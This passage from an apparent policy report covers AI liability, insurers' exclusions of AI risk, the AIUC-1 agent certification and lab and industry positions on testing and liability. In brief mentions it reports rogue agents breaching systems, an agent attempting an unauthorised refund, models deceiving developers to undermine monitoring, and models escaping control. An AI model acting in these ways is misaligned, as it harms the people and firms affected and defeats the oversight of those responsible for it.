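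OpenAI did make commitments to politicians. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents, including immediate reporting of incidents (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Viranna noted that the commitments came only "when a parliament asked for them".

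The Australian government's own review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has no chapter devoted to what the government should require when it buys AI. Its chapters deal with reporting duties, regulation, criminal offences and incident management.

The customers' silence fits the theory fairly well. Neither Hugging Face nor the Medicare portal was harmed through an agent it had bought, so even a perfect supplier check would not have protected them. OpenAI's customers lost no money from its agents' attacks on others. A bank might still take the incidents as a warning that an agent inside its own systems could do something similar. It would naturally respond by restricting what the agent can reach, which it can do without asking OpenAI for anything.

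It is also early to expect visible changes, because large companies often review their suppliers once a year. Their questionnaires are private, so some may have added questions that nobody outside has seen. JPMorgan dated its last set of supplier controls December 2025, so its next revision is an obvious place to look for a change.

Supervisors may act before customers do. In November 2026 John Lonsdale, who heads Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, said that two of its three concerns about AI had worsened (Wood (2026), in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*). Recamara (2026), in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*, reported that the regulator will include AI-driven disruption in its stress test for the first time in 2027 and that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore. An Australian bank that has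 to show how it would cope with the failure of an AI supplier will need information from that supplier, and it can point to the regulator when it asks.

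## Insurance: what insurers exclude, price and test

A deployer that cannot recover a loss from its supplier may still be able to insure against it. Until recently, many deployers' ordinary policies covered some AI failures because the policies did not mention AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for removing that cover. A few specialist firms now sell separate AI policies, and one of them ties its cover to a testing standard.

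### What a policy pays for, and what an exclusion removes

Suppose a retailer's AI shopping assistant tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix. The fumes injure her, and she claims $400,000 from the retailer. Most businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers injury to outsiders and damage to their property, so the insurer pays the retailer's lawyers and any damages up to the policy's limit.

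The insurer can then normally use the retailer's legal rights to pursue anyone else who was at fault (subrogation). If the retailer's contract caps the developer's liability at $200,000, the cap applies to the insurer too. An insurer that covers AI errors therefore has its own reason to dislike these caps, and it loses that reason once it excludes AI.

General liability insurance does not cover every AI error. If a bank's AI assistant misquotes a repayment charge, the borrowers lose money but nobody is hurt, so the bank would claim on its professional liability (errors and omissions) policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) adds that cyber or property insurance might cover a business interrupted by an AI failure, and that directors' and officers' insurance might cover claims that a company overstated what its AI could do.

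Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, uses "silent AI" to mean cover that exists only because the policy doesn't exclude AI. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, has written three new forms that insurers can choose to add to end this cover. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and "advertising injury" (which includes libel) "arising out of" generative AI. Of the two narrower forms, CG 40 48 excludes only advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. If the retailer's policy included CG 40 47, the retailer would probably have to pay the $400,000 itself.

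The words "arising out of" are broad. According to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a builder that used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could have a later claim excluded. Verisk's definition of generative AI also includes systems that write code. If a model wrote part of a lift's control software, an insurer could argue that an accident in the lift arose out of generative AI, although no court has yet ruled on how far the wording extends.

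W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. This exclusion matters more to a bank than CG 40 47 does, because most of the harm the bank's AI assistant could cause is financial.

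### How many insurers have withdrawn

By late November 2025, AIG, Great American and Berkley were asking American regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI claims (Clarke, 2025, *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims*). AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims would probably increase (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests. State regulators approved more than 80% of them, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

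The best available count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. Rosanes reported that the marketplace had found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions as of 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were already in force. But an insurer that files three forms in 49 states and the District of Columbia creates 150 records, so fewer than thirty such insurers could account for the total.

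A filing also only permits an insurer to use a form. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) overstates the evidence in its headline, because the article's figure counts filings, not policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Two days after the Rosanes article, the same trade publication ran *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) under the page title "Most carriers are silent on AI". The filings show that many insurers want the option of excluding AI, but nobody has published how many customers have lost cover.

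Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions for AI could make a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses it, and that some insurers may prefer to charge more for the risk. She thought policyholders might have the most influence over the outcome, through what they buy and negotiate at renewal.

The most prominent objection so far has come from Marsh, a broker that finds cover for corporate customers. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and pointed to "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that AI is often impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh makes money by placing insurance,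 so it would naturally prefer more of it, but Studer's point also applies to the lift accident.

### Policies written for AI

A deployer that loses cover can try to replace it with a stand-alone AI liability policy. PYMNTS lists Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, and the start-ups Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker as sellers. Their policies have limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. Armilla writes policies at Lloyd's of London on behalf of established insurers, and its backers include Swiss Re and Axis Capital (Araullo (2026), in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*).

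These policies do not yet fill the gap for ordinary businesses. Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product replaced the cover that the exclusions remove. An admitted insurer holds a state licence, and if the insurer fails, a state guarantee fund generally pays its customers' claims. By contrast, stand-alone cyber insurance was already on sale when ISO excluded cyber risk from general liability policies.

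Businesses say they want cover for generative AI. The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. FAnews reported that more than 90% were interested in such cover and that two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. However, respondents were not committing to buy, and insurers commissioned the survey. Firms that used the technology heavily or had already suffered a serious incident were more interested than others, a possible sign of adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are the keenest to buy.

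The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in 2025 with $15 million, offers insurers a way to tell good risks from bad. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and sells insurance alongside it. In February 2026 the company announced a policy that covers ElevenLabs, a maker of voice agents, for data leaks and financial losses from invented answers. Established insurers back the policy, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

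### What AIUC-1 tests

The July 2026 release of the standard has 51 current requirements in six areas. AIUC sent the full text, with its *Response to Consultation*, to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

| Area | Requirements | Example | Outside tests every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | None |
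| Security | 10 | Stop an agent from exceeding its authority | Deliberate attacks on the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before launch | Harmful answers, off-topic answers and customer-defined risks |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers | Invented answers and misuse of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Check the supplier of the underlying model | None |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | None |

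AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, the same failure that worried the bank in earlier examples. The company running the agent must limit it to approved tools, cap the number or value of its transactions and record each action, all of which it can do without changing the model. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed those limits.

The two requirements on society come closer than anything else in these insurance arrangements to addressing the dangers that deployers have little commercial reason to care about. But a company need only "implement or document" safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and no outside party then tests them. A software firm could probably comply by recording the safeguards its model's developer already has.

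AIUC-1 certifies an agent as a company has set it up, and places no duty on the developer of the underlying model. AIUC argues that testing the model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. That is right for a refund agent, whose safety depends heavily on its permissions. The standard addresses developers indirectly, by requiring companies to vet model suppliers on data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance. That requirement does not mention dangerous capabilities or how a model behaves when unmonitored. A repository of model cards, which might tell the deployer more, is optional.

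Before the audit, AIUC's staff help the company find and fix gaps in its controls, and the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks (Cloud Security Alliance). An accredited auditor, such as Schellman or BSI, examines the company's policies and records, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The company chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to use. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compared the commercial arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

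AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if the agents it certified failed. The more of each loss AIUC bears itself, the more this should reassure a buyer. If the established insurers behind its policies pay most of the claims, then those insurers, who do not run the tests, have more reason than AIUC to keep them strict.

Large deployers have some influence over the AIUC-1 standard. The consortium behind it includes JP Morgan, along with sellers of business software such as Salesforce and Oracle, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is also a member. JP Morgan can use its membership to press for tests of the agents it buys, although the software firms in the consortium will have to pass those tests.

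### Could insurers act as regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurers can do some of a regulator's work. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to prevent them. They can charge careful customers less, require precautions, inspect premises and refuse customers who fail the inspection. They also see claims from many companies, so they can learn faster than any one customer which precautions work. Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, likewise told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Participants in the RAND panel that Saunders-Medina summarised expected insurers to require documentation, testing and monitoring.

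Insurers have promoted safety with earlier technologies. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked for a lower fire premium because he had made his mill safer. His insurer refused, so Allen and other owners founded a mutual company that insured well-protected mills. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered. Insurers also helped pay for Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894.

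The laboratory is the precedent that matters most for AI developers, because testing a lamp before sale put pressure on its manufacturer. Nothing comparable yet links insurance for deployers to the testing of general-purpose models. AIUC-1 changes how a deployer sets up its agent, much as boiler inspectors mostly changed how a factory looked after its boiler.

AI is also harder to insure than a boiler, partly because insurers have little history to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 500 AI agents that passed a test and 500 that did not, and that passing halves the yearly chance of a large claim from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer would need about 70 claims to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At an expected 7.5 claims a year, that would take about nine years, and by then its customers would be using quite different models. Test results and near misses can supply evidence sooner,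 which is one reason to share them, but insurers still have to guess how closely failures in a test track losses in use.

One faulty model can also produce many claims at once. An insurer covering the thousand retailers from the earlier contract example, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $3 million mistake, would pay $30 million a year on average. If the mistakes are independent, claims will exceed $60 million in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer can hold a modest reserve. If all the retailers use the same model and any fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $3 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon called such losses "aggregated, systemic, correlated" (Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

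This concentration might make insurers better advocates than their customers, though. If the developer removed the fault, each retailer would save an expected $30,000 a year, while their common insurer would save $30 million, at least until competition forced it to cut its premiums. In Olson's terms, the insurer has enough at stake to lobby alone. But it can protect itself much more cheaply, without the developer doing anything, by adding an exclusion, lowering its limits or accepting fewer customers that rely on the same model.

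Competition could also weaken insurers' standards. A company that finds one insurer's tests burdensome can go to another with a shorter questionnaire. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) doubted that insurers generally regulate their customers' conduct as well as supporters of the idea believe. Insurers could agree on a minimum standard, but most of their customers would have to be able to meet it.

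A policy's limit removes much of the insurer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays $50 million whether the harm comes to $50 million or $50 billion, so it gains nothing from preventing harm beyond that amount. The Geneva Association lists excessive maximum losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. A government could cover losses above a threshold, as the United States did for terrorism after the September 2001 attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion. That would keep cover available, but insurers would have little reason to worry about losses above the threshold, so the government would have to set the safety conditions itself.

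Cyber insurance is the closest modern test, and its record is mixed. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, found that cyber insurance had improved companies' security less than its supporters had hoped. As ransomware losses rose around that time, insurers became stricter and often required a second proof of identity at login. This probably pushed some companies to adopt a useful precaution. But insurers mostly asked about customers' own logins and backups, and a customer could answer well while running badly written software.

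### Whether lost cover turns deployers against developers

An exclusion moves losses back to the deployer, which should make the deployer keener to recover them from the developer. There is no public sign yet that deployers are responding this way. Doyle appealed to insurers, and Saini's report of the appeal does not mention developers' liability. McMullin advised policyholders to find other ways to close the gaps in their cover. A law firm quoted by PYMNTS recommended steps a company can take alone, without waiting for legislation: reviewing policies, buying specialist cover, testing for bias and improving internal controls.

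It may be too soon. The exclusions took effect from January 2026. Many companies will encounter them only when they renew their policies, and some won't notice them until an insurer refuses a claim. There have been so few claims to date that hardly any deployers have had to pay for a large loss they thought was insured.

Exclusions may also make developer liability less useful to deployers. The software firm that sold the retailer its assistant buys insurance too, and an exclusion like Berkley's applies to developing AI as well as using it. If the firm loses its cover, the retailer has more reason to sue it but less chance of collecting. The bar association's template requires vendors to carry cyber-liability insurance, but this helps only if the policy still covers AI. A large lab could pay damages from its own funds, which gives deployers a reason to want the lab to be liable as well as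 the software firm.

The aftermath of the 2017 NotPetya attack suggests that businesses harmed by an AI failure would first pursue their insurers. The malware disabled computers at Maersk, Merck and Mondelez, among others. Companies without cyber insurance claimed on property policies that did not mention cyber risk, and insurers resisted, according to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026). Merck and Mondelez sued their insurers, and property insurers began to file cyber exclusions. Companies could hardly sue the attackers, but after an AI failure the deployer would know who developed the model, and the developer might well have the money to pay.

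## Position papers: AI developers, banks, insurers and retailers

Businesses also tell lawmakers what they want, mostly through policy papers, comment letters and trade associations. Deployers are pressing for stricter standards only if they ask for more than developers already accept, so the developers' own requests are the baseline. That baseline is now fairly high for catastrophic-risk testing, because the largest labs support compulsory tests that few of their customers have requested. It is much lower on liability for ordinary mistakes.

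### What the labs accept on testing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for American AI regulation in June 2026, and all three want special rules for the most capable models. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

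OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would test each model and recommend safeguards, but could not stop its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Commenting on the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that the requirement would therefore be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test models. The paper also proposes that an outside auditor check each year whether large developers follow their own safety rules.

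Anthropic's proposal would require each covered developer to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator examine its models. The evaluator would publish a review of the report, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. Developers would also have to publish a system card, which is similar to a model card but longer, when they release a significantly more capable model.

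Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision, similar to the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Auditors would check each year whether a lab had followed its published safety framework. The lab could respond to their findings before they finished the report, which would go to the regulator confidentially.

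A bank choosing a model would learn different things under each plan. OpenAI's plan would require developers to disclose what the government's evaluation found and how they responded. Anthropic's plan would let the bank read an outsider's criticism. Under Google's plan, the bank could read the lab's framework but not the audit, so the bank would have to trust the regulator to act on any serious findings.

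These tests check whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, or escapes control, but not how often the bank's assistant misquotes a fee. Banks and hospitals mostly ask suppliers about accuracy, security and changes. A trade association could therefore ask for more than the labs do by calling for compulsory reliability tests, even if it had no interest in catastrophic risks.

OpenAI also wants the federal government, a large customer, to set stricter rules for what it buys. It proposes that agencies stop buying products for sensitive work if those products rely on unevaluated frontier models. By comparison, JPMorgan's 2025 changes to its supplier requirements included nothing specific to AI. OpenAI may have commercial reasons for its proposal, which would put rivals at a disadvantage if their models had not been through a recognised evaluation.

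### Promises about behaviour

Anthropic's framework addresses alignment more than the published requests from banks and hospitals do. It would require developers to tell the government within 15 days if a model deceived them in order to undermine their controls or monitoring, provided this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This requirement does not entitle customers to a guarantee against such behaviour or to compensation if it occurs.

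A disclosure rule could still make such promises easier to obtain. Anthropic wants system cards to describe a model's "intended and observed" behaviours. In its 2025 contract, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation. If a bank persuaded OpenAI to describe an assistant's intended behaviour in that documentation, OpenAI would be in breach whenever the assistant behaved differently. The bank would then have a claim it lacks today, though only up to the liability cap.

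### What the labs say about liability

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers of the most capable models from liability if a model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have needed a public safety plan and could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill as "a get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, said it offered near-total protection in exchange for very little.

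Less than two months later, OpenAI wrote in its federal plan that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This may not be a change of position, because a shield with exceptions for recklessness is arguably not a blanket one. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI states liability as a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a usable standard.

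A shield of this kind could be expensive for some deployers. Suppose a chemical company uses a model to help run a plant, the model's error contributes to an explosion, and neighbouring businesses suffer $2 billion in property damage. A court finds the chemical company 60% at fault and the developer 40%. Without the shield, the developer's share is $800 million. With it, the chemical company could have to pay that $800 million as well under joint and several liability. If each defendant is liable only for its own share of the fault, the neighbours would bear the $800 million.

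Most deployers have far less at stake in such a bill. If one faulty update led a thousand retailers to honour $3 billion of mistaken discounts, the shield would not apply, because nobody would be hurt and no property would be damaged. Retailers would have little commercial reason to spend money fighting the bill.

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that complied with federal rules would get no immunity, safe harbour or presumption in its favour, and federal law would leave most state claims intact. In Illinois, Anthropic also supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. A deployers' association that only asked Congress to keep the existing right to sue would therefore be asking for no more than Anthropic, a leading lab, already does.

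Google would rely largely on existing law for everyday AI products, on the principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. It says that AI raises questions for established law, including how to assign responsibility. The principle alone does not determine whether a bank or its AI supplier pays for a wrong answer.

### The software industry's case against strict liability

BSA, the software association that supported UCITA, objected to strict liability in December 2025. In BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, Craig Albright called strict liability "a poor fit for AI systems" because the outcome depends heavily on how a customer uses the product. BSA prefers a duty of care, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Developers and deployers would each have this duty, with obligations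 that match what they know and control.

BSA's example of a deployer is a bank that buys a tool to detect fraud. The developer can assess the risks from training the model, while the bank understands the risks of blocking a customer's payment. Dividing responsibility this way helps a bank whose supplier made an avoidable mistake, but the bank is still responsible for its own choices, and neither company pays if both took reasonable care.

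Albright compares a developer to a farmer who sells eggs to a bakery. If the bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill, the farmer should not have to pay. The comparison works for a bank that gives its assistant an outdated fee schedule. It works less well for an update that makes the model misread European dates, because the bank could not have removed that fault by using the model carefully.

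The choice between the two legal standards may also matter less than BSA implies. Under product liability, an injured person must still show that the product was defective. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. The standards differ more when a product departs from its intended design even though the manufacturer took every precaution. It is hard to say whether an unpredictable answer from a model is a defect of that kind.

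In July 2026 NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, asked the Federal Trade Commission to distinguish between developers and deployers and to create safe harbours for companies that adopt safeguards in good faith. This would help developers directly. A safe harbour encourages them to adopt safeguards, but it can also leave a customer with nobody to sue when a safeguard fails.

These proposals all depend on distinguishing developers from deployers. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that this distinction invites evasion, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both develop and deploy models, and that federal law should cover whoever provides a model to the public. That would stop a lab from avoiding a duty by changing roles. But a bank with a chatbot might also count as providing a model to the public, and banks would be unlikely to welcome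 being regulated like a lab.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's more detailed proposal was weaker than its June framework. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

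Evaluators could certify themselves, and would not need a licence or have to meet government standards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared this unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had described the same danger in June, when it suggested that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign good ones to developers at random.

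Many banks and hospitals cannot test a general-purpose model properly, so they would like to rely on someone else's evaluation. But if AI labs can choose a lenient evaluator, customers learn little from a favourable report, and a careful bank still has to ask its own questions.

The draft would let the government block a model only in an emergency. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

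Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In June, Anthropic had listed broader options, including a ban on further releases by a developer that had not completed its required reports or evaluations.

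Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated the company's ideas into legislative language and did not contain everything it wanted. He said that it preserves state common law on liability and that its risk threshold "does not absolve companies of liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to revise the wording that would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim also thought the draft had good security provisions and handled containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act.

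Deployers might prefer Anthropic's high threshold to the stronger powers that safety advocates want. A bank whose assistant runs on a blocked model would lose the service at once and might need months to test a replacement. Mowshowitz argued that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and litigate later, and that it had already done much the same to Anthropic's Fable 5 without a formal procedure. A bank could reasonably want a clearer procedure but oppose one that allowed faster takedowns.

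### What the bankers ask for

Of the groups representing deployers, the American Bankers Association has most clearly asked for more oversight of AI suppliers. In its response to NTIA's 2023 inquiry, it said that existing regulators should continue to supervise banks, which mostly deploy the technology. But it added that "there must be an additional layer to oversee the vendors" that build and maintain AI programs (Banking Exchange, *How to Regulate Banks’ Use of AI*).

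Even then, the bankers were not clearly asking for stronger standards than the developers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. His proposal would have placed a much heavier duty on a few labs, while the bankers' request may have covered many more suppliers, including makers of credit-scoring tools that are not frontier AI.

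The American Bankers Association's later requests put more weight on voluntary measures. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, it asked for AI rules to cover everyone involved, including outside suppliers, but encouraged voluntary model cards and certifications, according to Wolf & Company's *The ABA’s Vision for AI Risk Management*. Replying to a 2026 Financial Stability Board consultation, it described model cards and system cards as industry-led measures that can support banks' checks on suppliers.

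Anthropic proposes making system cards compulsory for the largest developers, a stricter rule than its customers' association has requested. The two requests differ in scope, though, because Anthropic's rule would cover a handful of labs and focus on catastrophic risks. A community bank might find a voluntary card from a small vendor of fraud software more useful.

The American Bankers Association has also asked for relief from regulation. In October 2025 the White House science office was collecting ideas for regulatory reforms to promote AI. The association replied that banks already face an extensive compliance regime (ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025)). It asked for any new rules to be flexible and based on risk, and for federal law to override state law (FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption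 of State Law*).

That last request is similar to what the labs want. OpenAI would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. A bank with customers in fifty states has an ordinary reason to prefer one set of rules. But many new duties for developers begin in state laws, so a broad federal override could remove duties that would have helped the bank.

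In a request to the same office, the Consumer Bankers Association asked the government to clarify how guidance on model risk and outside suppliers applies to banks, non-banks and their service providers. Clearer guidance could help a bank insist on answers from an AI developer, but it could also let the bank end its inquiries sooner.

In January 2026 the American Bankers Association urged the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to modernise how it examines banks' suppliers, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision* (2026) reported. The OCC had asked about community banks' relationships with the companies that run their central record-keeping systems. The association said examiners should assess whether a supplier can help banks comply with new laws, as well as its computer security, according to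 FindKnowDo's *ABA Urges OCC to Supervise Outside Service Providers*. It complained that some of these companies "hinder community bank modernization" and restrict access to essential data.

This complaint was about record-keeping companies rather than AI labs, but it suggests that banks would like the government to examine their AI developers. An examination might give banks information they could not obtain themselves, at little cost and without antagonising a supplier. It also carries much less risk for them than a new right to sue, which could be used against a bank as well as its developer. Bankers may therefore press for examinations long before they press for developer liability.

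### Retailers, insurers and the Chamber

Retailers have made a similar argument in the debate over a federal privacy law. The National Retail Federation and its allies argued that the law should put duties directly on service providers, because a shop cannot rely on a contract to protect its customers' data when a giant technology company writes the contract. The same reasoning would apply to a retailer that accepts an AI lab's standard terms.

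The federation also opposed letting consumers sue to enforce such a privacy law. A retailer can want more duties for its suppliers but fewer lawsuits, because many of the lawsuits would name the retailer. If the federation took both positions on AI, it would support an agency that could fine developers but oppose letting injured customers sue for compensation.

Property and casualty insurers have long had an interest in limiting lawsuits because they pay many of the resulting judgments. Their main association, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, was formed in a merger that included one of UCITA's opponents. That history doesn't show which side the association would take on AI liability, because insurers fought UCITA as buyers of software, but an AI liability bill would also affect the claims they pay for their policyholders.

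An insurer that covers both sides of a dispute may be indifferent to who is liable. Suppose the same company insures a retailer and the software firm that supplied its AI assistant. If a new law moves a $400,000 claim from the retailer to the firm, the insurer still pays $400,000. If the law also leads more people to sue, the insurer pays more. The insurer would benefit only if the law led the firm to prevent accidents, or if the firm could pass the loss on to a developer that another company insures.

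For decades, the US Chamber of Commerce has campaigned against what it considers excessive litigation, and it runs a separate body, the Institute for Legal Reform, to do this. Its members include both AI developers and deployers, so a proposal to shift losses between the two groups would divide them, while one to reduce lawsuits against businesses could appeal to them all.

### Who asks developers to pay more

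In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks, promoted a model bill that would make the developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argued that developers use their contracts with business customers to move responsibility to smaller companies with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model".

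A small software firm could have written that sentence, but the bill would not solve most of the firm's problems and would do little to change its everyday contracts. The bill deals with catastrophes, while the firm's usual loss is a customer's claim over a wrong answer. The firm might still support the campaign on principle, or because it fears being the only solvent defendant after a disaster.

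The App Association, which represents small software companies, is more cautious. In September 2025 it moderated a panel on how to divide liability among the companies that build and use an AI system. The association recommended its own framework, which assigns responsibility according to what each company knows and how far it can reduce the risk. This resembles Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider" test. The panel discussed whether AI is a product, which would imply strict liability, or a service, which would imply negligence. The association's account of the event leaves that question open.

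### The requests side by side

A blank cell in this table marks a gap in the evidence. It does not mean that the group has no position.

| Group | Developer liability | Testing and disclosure | Behavioural guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "blanket" safe harbours, after support for a conditional shield in Illinois | Compulsory government evaluation and yearly audits, with no power to block a release | |
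| Anthropic | Keep most state claims, with no immunity for compliance | Compulsory outside evaluation, risk reports and system cards | Reports to government of models that deceive their developer |
| Google | Existing law for everyday products | Yearly audits, confidential to an industry-funded regulator | |
| BSA | Duty of care for each role, no strict liability | Risk assessments by developers and deployers | |
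| NetChoice | Safe harbours for good-faith safeguards | | |
| American Bankers Association | | More oversight of suppliers, voluntary model cards | |
| Consumer Bankers Association | | Clearer guidance for banks and their service providers | |
| App Association | Responsibility according to knowledge and ability to reduce risk | | |
| National Retail Federation | Direct duties for service providers, in privacy law | | |
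| American Property Casualty Insurance Association | Fewer lawsuits in general | | |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Fewer lawsuits in general | | |
| Future of Life Institute (campaign group) | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | | |

The bankers' requests for supplier oversight could cover many companies that the labs' plans would not. But they are less demanding, because the bankers encourage voluntary documents while the labs accept compulsory evaluation by outsiders. Neither group asks for a rule that would give customers a binding guarantee of how a model will behave.

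An association's letter is a poor guide to what its keenest members want. Suppose 80 of an association's 100 members would support a law that makes developers liable for their models' faults, 15 do not care, and 5 sell AI products. If those five are large and threaten to leave, the staff may well drop the subject and write instead about federal override of state laws, which no member opposes. The letter would then look the same as one from an association whose members had never thought about developer liability.

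The questions agencies ask also shape the answers. The White House science office asked which reforms would promote AI, so a bank that replied with a list of new duties for developers would not have answered the question. The Comptroller's office received complaints about suppliers in response to a question about problems with them.

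## Case study: hospitals, doctors and the federal rule on AI model cards

Unlike bankers, who have encouraged voluntary model cards, American hospitals and doctors defended compulsory ones. In February 2026 their associations asked the federal government to keep a rule requiring a card for each predictive tool in certified health record software. Software makers had long complained about the work involved. In October the government dropped the requirement, although it granted several of the associations' other requests.

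### What the cards told a hospital

Hospitals keep patients' records in software from companies such as Epic and Oracle, and this software often includes predictive tools. A sepsis alert, for example, tracks a patient's vital signs and blood tests and warns staff when this dangerous reaction to infection seems likely.

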